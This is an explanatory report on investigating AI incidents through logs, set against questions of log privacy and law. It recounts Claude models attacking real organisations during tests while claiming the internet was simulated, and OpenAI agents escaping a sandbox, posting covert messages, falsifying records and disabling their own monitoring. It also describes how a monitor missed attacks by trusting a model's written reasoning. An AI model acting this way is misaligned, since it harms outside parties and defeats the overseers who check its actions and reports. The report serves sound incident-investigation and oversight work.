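Even a complete log is useful only if someone reads it. In seven test runs in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had a transcript of every run, but about seven months passed before anyone noticed the break-in recorded in the oldest one. To learn from a failure like this, someone has to detect it, explain it, tell the people affected and correct its cause. Anthropic had trouble with the first two steps, and other companies' cases stalled at other steps.

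### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. While looking for the hidden text, the models attacked systems on the real internet.

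Neither company noticed. Anthropic went looking only after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

- 23 July: Anthropic started searching its transcripts. It found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.
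- 24 July: It identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April.
- 27 July: It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations.
- 30 July: It published an account of what had happened.

At first Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, the model had got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another organisation's records can expose a failure only if someone there checks them.

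Anthropic found the three incidents about a day after it started looking. They had gone unnoticed for up to three months because nobody had a reason to search for them.

### The batch that the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.

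Anthropic's September assessment describes a warning sign in that transcript. The model had accidentally made its own task impossible, realised this and tried to end the run. The command failed because of a second configuration error, and the model tried seven more times. An automatic alert for any agent that tries to stop and can't would probably have led someone to check this run in January, even without detecting an attack.

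Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and agents that other agents had started. A first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

People couldn't have done this review by hand. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 850 years of full-time work. Ten minutes would also be far too little for runs like the ones Anthropic was looking for, which each involved 10 to 34 hours of activity. But a reviewing model makes mistakes too. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, staff would have 9,200 false alarms to read.

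Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what these looked like. A more convincing test would be to hide several dozen invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. The search would also have missed any agent that falsified its results without leaving a sign of internet access, because the first filter would have removed its transcript before it reached the reviewing model.

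### Why spot checks fail

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A sample would probably miss most of the refund agent's double payments, and these incidents were far rarer than those payments.

Suppose a reviewer picks one million of the 481 million transcripts at random. Each of the seven incident runs has a 1 in 481 chance of being in the sample, so the chance of including at least one is 1 − (480/481)^7, or about 1.4%. The reviewer would need about 45 million transcripts for a 50% chance and about 167 million for a 95% chance, and would still have to notice what was wrong in any incident run the sample included.

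Choosing which runs to read helps much more than reading more of them. Six of the seven runs were among the 141,006 in the first search. A random 1% of those, about 1,410 runs, would have had a 6% chance of including one, which is four times the chance for about a seven-hundredth of the reading.

Sampling the test environments would have been even better in this case. The open internet connection was a fault in the environment, so a single check of each environment could have found it, whatever the model did there. Four of the seven runs were repeats of the same exercise, so checking every environment once before using it would have had a good chance of preventing all four.

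### What the models said they believed

At first, in July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It said the models had thought they were in a simulation and had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It based this on the reasoning traces, in which the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been reckless about possible harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

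In the run that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

To find out whether the evidence supported that decision, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original reasoning trace, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions, described the results as part of the simulation for 72%, and ignored the question for the other 27%.

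The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had only one question to answer while the original model was working on a task. That could explain why the original often ignored the question, but not why it so often gave the opposite answer. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but something about the run stopped it from doing so.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers, but by the 250th of its 1,881 actions this had fallen to about 15%. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. An investigator who asked only once could therefore have reached very different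 conclusions about what the model believed, depending on when and how they asked.

### Rerunning the models with different evidence

A rerun doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own behavior. Anthropic still had the models and the exact text of each run, so it could change the evidence in a transcript and replay part of the run, much like the replay suggested for the refund agent.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened in the reruns |
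|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real much more often (88%, up from 11%), but still went outside the exercise about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never went ahead with its original plan |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the target was an established business | 67% still acted against the target, compared with 69% before the change |
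| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% acted against the target, mostly by reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | None acted against the target |
| Internal research model | Gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of finding its target shut down |

All three models had attacked real organisations, but the reruns suggest different remedies. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated the attack as authorised, so more evidence that the company was real made no difference. The internal research model mostly needed a way to stop. Mythos 5 is the most worrying, because it became much more likely to state that the target might be real but did not act more cautiously.

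The reruns also undermined an encouraging result. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might behave better. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original log was an accurate record of a lucky outcome. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would carry on for more than 120 actions about half the time.

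Another experiment tested how long an instruction keeps affecting the model. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Instructions at the start of a run might therefore have little effect hundreds of actions later, though Anthropic didn't test that directly.

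Reruns also have weaknesses. A model restarted partway through a transcript sees everything it has already done, including its earlier misbehaviour, and may continue in the same way. In the longer reruns, another Claude model had to make up the replies from the outside world. Other models also graded most of the results, and staff couldn't check every grade. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between versions of the same transcript, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will affect the grades of both.

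Anthropic still says it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a little odd given what happened in July. The traces are useful for finding possible explanations, but the reruns seem better for deciding what to change.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also tried to check what Mythos 5 wrote against its internal activity, using a tool that turns this activity into short written descriptions. The model's text referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool produced a description of something as real. A second tool found slightly more activity linked to words like "perhaps" when the model was calling the environment simulated than when it wasn't.

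This might mean that the model had doubts it never wrote down. But the first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second gives only scores for single words. For some of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the first tool's output described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this could simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic treats these results alone as inconclusive about whether the model knew what it was doing.

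A transcript doesn't contain the model's internal activity. To examine that activity, an investigator has to run the transcript through the model again, which requires the model's weights or the deepest access that developers give assessors.

### From the log back to a training decision

Anthropic also looked for the cause in its training records. It found no single cause, but it found a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Anthropic worried that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

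Anthropic is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained an earlier copy of the model on a wider range of such exercises and scored it for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The copy averaged about 2.8, versus 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Finding this decision took the link between behaviour logs and development records that Kroll described, because the logs of the incident could not have shown it. Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for what its development records contain. METR signed an agreement for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, but it doesn't seem to have published its findings by early December 2026.

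### What Anthropic changed

By 31 August, Anthropic had built a program that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape from its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic also expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other work agents do inside the company.

It asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker safeguards to follow similar rules. They should keep tests off the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should check that every exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often start looking elsewhere. They should also phrase limits as instructions to the model, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains a clear rule even if someone leaves the connection open. The statement "You do not have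 internet access" would be false in that case, and the model may start to doubt what it sees.

These measures compensate for each other's weaknesses. The experiment with reminders suggests that a rule given at the start of a long run may lose its effect, so it makes sense to have a program monitor the run as well.

The old transcripts were also useful for testing monitors. The new blocking program reliably caught the behaviour in them. An existing monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 run, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July. When the monitor was given the actions and results without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

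A model's reasoning can still help a monitor catch failures. In the internal research model's run, the same monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. It would be safer to have a monitor read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

A monitor has to detect known incidents at a high rate without interfering with ordinary runs. Anthropic's customer-facing cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July, but the company doesn't use them in these tests because they also block much of what the tests are meant to measure.

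Anthropic has since added simulated versions of the incidents to its pre-release tests. In the capture-the-flag version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only when they had concluded, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these tests don't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

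### How other cases compare

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| False police tip from an Anthropic model | July | About two months later | October |
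| OpenAI's other published cases | Mostly May and June | Varied | By 16 October |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack quickly and brought in outside investigators within about a week. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged, although OpenAI had meant to keep those agents isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

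The investigators planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data, and then a third time to provide a more complete set of transcripts, because METR's second report to the company had pointed out gaps. In both companies' investigations, people discovered that something was missing when the company prepared records for an outsider or an outsider worked with them. METR had also thought that a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase of the agents' work, and learned from the extra data that it was an agent's name.

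The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. For common behaviour, though, a small sample was enough. In nine of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received work that came, directly or through others, from the same coordinating agent. From that sample alone, the true share was probably between 15% and 50%, which is too imprecise for some purposes but shows that the coordination was widespread.

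Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though always on a small scale. Outside records, such as those kept by the systems the agents contacted, would help detect this too.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own systems, and its plans for preventing a repeat. METR could explain a great deal about what the agents did and why they joined in, but it couldn't assess how their training had contributed or whether the corrections would work.

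OpenAI may also have been slow to detect related behaviour. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. The office also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood.

METR has since called for deeper investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to rerun every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did some of this itself, and its reruns overturned two of its conclusions. But such work takes time, so METR also sees value in narrower first investigations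 that establish the basic facts quickly.

OpenAI went on to publish more cases. A Fortune article from October 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, put the total at 19, most of them from May or June. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), covered two more recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a harmless kind of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Without an explanation, OpenAI can block the particular behaviour but can't be confident about where it might reappear.

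### The false police tip

Slow detection delayed the response to a false police tip, although the police had a copy from the start. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report what had happened. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

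The police and Anthropic each had a record, but neither record was likely to raise an alarm. The police had a message that looked like ordinary spam, so they had no reason to contact an AI company. Anthropic had a transcript of a model filling in a form on a website, which agents do all the time, so a search for attacks on computer systems could easily miss it. To catch this kind of failure, a monitor would have to consider what the form was for and whether anyone had asked the model to send it.

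Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude did things it shouldn't have on real websites. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved and described the known effects as minimal. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension would prevent another false tip during a test, but it does little to prevent similar actions by agents that need the internet for their work.

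### Who decides what comes to light

Developers made most of the decisions in these cases about what to search and what to publish. Writing in Fortune shortly after the first disclosures, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew about the hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise.

This seems right for Anthropic's first three incidents, since the two organisations it first reached had noticed nothing. It is less certain for the attack on Hugging Face, which the company reported to law enforcement. In at least one case, an outside organisation made the first report. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire,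 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a public software site. Anthropic later called the behaviour severe. The institute was running the test, so it didn't have to wait for Anthropic to search its logs.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a US federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to produce documents and testimony. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Such a body could have looked beyond 13 July without asking OpenAI to widen the scope, and could have examined whether OpenAI's corrections were adequate. It would have been much less help with Anthropic's January incident before August, because Anthropic didn't yet know there was anything to investigate.

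## Who may keep and read the logs

An investigator with the power to demand a company's logs would also read many private messages. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers' plans. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, describes this as a paradox. People need to be able to audit a medical agent because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

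### Data protection and the refund agent's customers

Chappidi and colleagues set out three principles that data-protection laws in many countries share. Purpose limitation means keeping and using records only for specific purposes. Data minimisation means recording only what is necessary for those purposes, and storage limitation means keeping it only as long as necessary. But someone designing a log for investigations would rather keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which detail will explain a failure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains all three principles and also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, for which they need records.

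Suppose a customer returning a pair of boots tells the refund agent that she hasn't been able to wear them since her foot surgery. To look for double payments, the shop needs the order number, the amounts, the refund numbers and the payment system's replies, but it doesn't need to know about the surgery. If she later complains that the agent misunderstood her, though, her message is the main evidence. Keeping these short records for 180 days and the full text of the conversation for only 30 would be a reasonable compromise.

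The provider may want to use the logged messages to train the next version of its system, and the shop's marketing staff may want to know which customers return a lot of clothes. Under the GDPR, neither can assume that they may use the log for these purposes if it was kept to investigate wrong payments.

The customer can also ask the shop to erase her messages. The shop could delete the text but keep its hash, so that the log's chain stays intact. It could keep the payment record for as long as the law requires, and it may also keep what it needs to defend a legal claim. Copies are harder to erase. If an engineer has pasted her message into a set of test cases, it will still be there after the shop deletes it from the log.

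### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

This conflict arose in a copyright case over billions of conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles without permission, and that ChatGPT reproduced the articles for its users. The logs would be evidence of how often it did so. But the publishers also alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its consumer logs since the day of the first lawsuit, according to a 16 May order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025).

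Three days earlier, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had told OpenAI to set aside and keep every output log it would otherwise delete, until further notice from the court. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days if the user deleted it or had chosen a "Temporary Chat". It also removed most data from business customers, who reach its models through their own software, after 30 days.

In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order overrode its users' decisions about their data. People used ChatGPT for household budgets and wedding vows, and some had deleted those conversations on the understanding that they would disappear. OpenAI also said that compliance would take months of engineering. The publishers wanted deleted conversations in particular because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the evidence. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no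 evidence of this and could sample the tens of billions of other conversations it already kept.

The publishers' theory was speculative, but a sample of the conversations that users kept could not have tested it. Preserving a random sample of the deleted conversations would have tested it with much less intrusion. The sample would have had to be large, because the publishers and their expert estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their content, or 10 to 60 in every million.

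The two sides agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore could not count on OpenAI having erased it. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to website domains the publishers had named.

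### What OpenAI handed over

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the conversations in it that mentioned the publishers' work.

In a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) proposed finding the relevant conversations, perhaps 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, by using search terms and matching strings of words. For the rest, the parties could use automatic labels without reading any text. OpenAI was already removing names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it pointed out that a conversation about someone's immigration status or trading strategy is still private without a name. It also complained that the court had shielded the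 Times's own chat logs from disclosure while ordering OpenAI to produce the logs of people who had no part in the case.

Wang ruled that the whole sample was relevant because conversations that reproduced articles bore on the publishers' claims and the rest on OpenAI's defence. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the ruling in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection, as reported in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning should worry anyone who keeps logs as a precaution, since it makes almost any stored conversation available for an unforeseen lawsuit.

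The publishers are the main source for what happened next, and OpenAI disputes their account. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang said this was over 1,000 per log and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers say it still hid many of their newspapers' names and web addresses, which they needed to search for.

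In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The News Plaintiffs say that by June 2023 OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations for its own tests and removed identifying details from them. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that this dataset had been on a computer they could inspect for more than a year. If so, the publishers had access to the evidence but didn't know it was there.

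The publishers also accuse OpenAI of ignoring the preservation order. They say it replaced more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. *The New York Times* and 16 other media organisations asked for financial penalties and other sanctions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The copyright question was still awaiting a ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

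### Hiding details in the text

The billions of redactions were a clumsy version of a common precaution. Here is the boot customer's message as different reviewers might see it:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Ana Ruiz, order 80522. I can't wear these boots since my foot surgery. This is the second time I've asked. |
| Light redaction | [name], order [number]. I can't wear these boots since my foot surgery. This is the second time I've asked. |
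| Heavy redaction | [name], order [number]. I can't wear these [item] since my [health]. This is the [number] time I've asked. |
| Pseudonyms | Customer K58, order Q21. I can't wear these boots since my foot surgery. This is the second time I've asked. |

Light redaction leaves in the mention of surgery, and a colleague who knew about the boots could guess whose message it was. Heavier redaction removes that mention, but also the word "second", from which an investigator might have learned that two separate runs had handled one refund. Chappidi and colleagues mention a more serious loss of this kind. To protect people's privacy, a police face-recognition system deleted the images of those it didn't recognise, which made it harder to find out whether the system was fair.

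Replacing names with pseudonyms preserves more information than deleting them. The software gives each name or order number a code and uses the same code every time, so an investigator can see that the same customer wrote twice. It should compute the codes with a secret key, because someone could recover a five-digit order number from a plain hash by trying every possibility. Anyone who holds the key can still reverse the process, and the GDPR treats such records as personal data. Pseudonyms also prevent some checks. For example, an auditor can't check whether the agent treats customers differently because of their surnames if the log has no surnames.

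### Locking the text away

Another approach is to keep the original text but encrypt it so that no single organisation can read it. The software encrypts each day's text with a new key, splits the key into shares and destroys the whole key. With a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any two of three holders can rebuild the key, but one alone learns nothing about it.

The method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the software picks a random slope of 3. It gives the shop the point (1, 10), the provider (2, 13) and an auditor (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, but the idea is the same. Deletion is also simple, because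 nobody can read the text after two of the holders destroy their shares.

The drawback of split keys is that nobody can casually search the archive. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents, it didn't know which ones it needed. If the keys had been split, the holders would have had to unlock all of them. A monitor can read each run before the software encrypts it, but it catches only what it already looks for.

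Tiered access is less strict. At the shop, customer-service managers might see only daily totals, engineers the short records, and a few investigators the full text after entering a reason. The system should record every time someone opens a full transcript. A good test of such arrangements, suggested by Jenkins and colleagues, is whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The weakness is again that a failure nobody suspects may be missed. If Anthropic's staff had been allowed to open transcripts only after a known incident, they might not have found the runs that their first search missed.

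### Contracts to keep nothing

Some business customers prefer that their supplier not keep their text. OpenAI offers them zero data retention on request, which means it stores neither their inputs nor its answers. At the time of the preservation order, OpenAI told customers with these agreements that the order didn't affect them because there was nothing to preserve.

If the refund agent's provider had such a contract with its language-model supplier, the boot customer's surgery would appear in only one company's records. The provider could still keep its own log of every run. But the supplier could no longer spot a fault that affected many of its customers, or notice someone spreading a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests, which is Anthropic's argument for keeping data for 30 days. If the provider lost or altered its log, nobody would have a second copy to compare it with.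 The customer also has to trust the contract, because it is very difficult to prove that a company has not kept a copy.

### Summaries that hide individuals

Companies can learn a good deal about how people use a model without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in 2024. It works roughly as follows:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation and notes features such as its language, leaving out identifying details.
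2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and analysts browse the results.

Anthropic used Clio on a million conversations. It also tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

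A summary for the shop might read "customers returning footwear for medical reasons: 214 conversations". That could reveal a badly made boot, but not the double refunds. The overpaid customers had sent ordinary requests, so Clio would put their conversations in ordinary groups, and the cause was in a reply from the payment system. The fourth step also removes rare events. Seven incident runs among 481 million would be far too few to form a group, unless the threshold were too low to protect anyone's privacy. For safety investigations, Anthropic has used a version that keeps the link to individual accounts, which recovers some of this information but provides less privacy.

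OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) similarly had models sort messages into categories so that its researchers didn't have to read them. But Clio's protection depends on models following instructions to leave out private details. *Urania* (2025), a system from Google researchers, adds a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It ensures that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means more privacy. With *ε* = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

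Software can meet this guarantee for a count by adding random noise, provided each person adds at most one to the count. With *ε* = 1 and the usual choice of noise, the published number is within three of the true one 95% of the time. A count of 300 is still useful, but a reader can't tell a true count of one from zero. The customer with the boots would want that protection, but it also means the method can't be used to find out what happened to her.

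### Publishing a log or publishing a proof

A company could publish only a cryptographic proof that it had followed its rules. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (Hicks, 2022) compares this with opening the logs, using two designs for supervising government requests for private data. One reveals only some statistics and a proof that officials followed the authorisation process. The other, which Hicks helped design, logs every request. Auditors can read all the entries, and individuals can read those about themselves and check that the official statistics include them.

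The proof protects confidentiality much better. But if officials haven't followed the process, it reveals very little about what went wrong. It also doesn't verify that the inputs are true, so an official who enters a false reason can still get a valid proof.

Hicks's more basic objection is that a proof of compliance doesn't show whether the rule was any good. In the case of the refund agent, the provider could prove that the payment system never paid the same refund number twice, even on the day of the double refunds. The agent had made up a new number for its second request, so every payment complied with the rule, but several hundred customers still received too much. Someone had to see both numbers beside the same order to realise that the rule was inadequate.

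The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how much access to logs can matter. Bugs in Horizon, the accounting system for local branches, produced false shortfalls. The Post Office made subpostmasters, who ran the branches, repay the money or face prosecution. Courts presumed that computer evidence was reliable unless someone showed otherwise. The Post Office had a log of known errors but didn't disclose it, and a single defendant had little chance of proving that the system was at fault. Subpostmasters forced enough disclosure to establish that Horizon was unreliable only when many of them sued together. Proof that Horizon had run its code as written might have made their position worse, since the code itself could be wrong.

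Proofs are still useful for rules that everyone accepts, such as a requirement that two people approve every opening of a full transcript. The benefits that Hicks describes don't require publishing customers' messages. The boot customer could see her own entries, an auditor could see everyone's, and the public could see the error rates.

### Records that watch the staff

The refund agent's log covers managers as well as customers. It records which manager approved a payment, when, and what was on the screen. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi and colleagues argue that keeping such records changes the work itself. They build on a 1993 theory by Philip Agre, who used "capture" to mean reorganising work so that computers can track it. An organisation breaks an activity into units, decides how the units fit together, gets people to work that way, installs tools to record the work, and analyses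 the records. People start to arrange their work around what the system records, as in "coffee badging", where employees who must come to the office tap in, have a coffee and leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours.

To see whether record-keeping for accountability has similar effects, the researchers recruited 400 people with software experience through an online platform and surveyed 100 who worked with algorithmic systems. They came from 21 countries, and most had been in their roles for five years or less. Eighty-seven said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. For example, some employees had become more careful about documenting their work.

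Less encouragingly, 47 respondents said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Another wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18 were concerned that someone might reuse the data for another purpose. One respondent believed that the GDPR and other rules "require endless retention of business activity records", which is close to the opposite of the storage limitation principle.

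The survey shows that these things happen, but the percentages are rough because each respondent described a whole organisation from one position in it, and the questions covered many kinds of algorithmic system and many reasons for keeping records. Only 31 respondents gave legal or regulatory compliance as a reason, so much of the staff monitoring might have happened without any demand for accountability.

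### The case for fuller records

The opposing worry is that powerful organisations will use privacy as an excuse to keep few records and show even fewer. Hicks notes that companies such as Uber have an incentive to obscure how their systems work, and may cite customer privacy as a reason. When Uber's system banned British drivers for alleged fraud, the drivers couldn't see the data behind the decision until an Amsterdam court ordered the company to disclose it. Sparse logs would not help drivers in that position. Chappidi and colleagues accept much of this, and say that making organisations visible to the people they affect is often the whole purpose of accountability rules.

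The Horizon case is a stronger argument for wider access to logs than for more recording. The Post Office had the error log all along, and the subpostmasters needed to see it. The ChatGPT dispute is similar if the publishers are right that OpenAI used millions of stored conversations for its own tests while telling the court how hard they were to provide. In both cases the organisation could read the records and its opponents could not. Deleting the records early would have removed that advantage, but it would also have left the opponents with no records to search for evidence.

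It matters a great deal whose conduct a record exposes and who can use it. At a shop where managers approve refunds, the time a manager spent looking at a refund before approving it could show whether the approval meant anything. If the shop also used that figure to rank managers by speed, they would learn to approve refunds sooner, and the log would contain many approvals by managers who hadn't read the requests. The shop could promise to consult the figure only when someone disputes a refund, and let managers see their own entries. It should write the promise into their contracts, because whoever runs the shop next year will have the same log and may want to use it differently.

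## What the law requires to be shown, recorded and reported

A contract can settle what the shop and its provider record, but people outside the contract depend on the law. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules and requires logs for some systems. American state laws mostly cover the few companies that train the most capable models, and deal with published documents, incident reports and audits.

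### Which systems the main EU rules cover

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are standalone systems for sensitive purposes, which the law firm Cooley lists as employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Others are safety components in products that the EU already regulates, such as toys and medical devices.

Refunds aren't on the list, so the Act doesn't require technical documentation or a log for the refund agent. But suppose the same provider also sells a system that ranks job applicants for employers in the EU. Hiring is on the list. In March, an update makes the system rank applicants lower if they have taken a career break. Most of these applicants are women, and nobody notices the change.

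### The technical documentation

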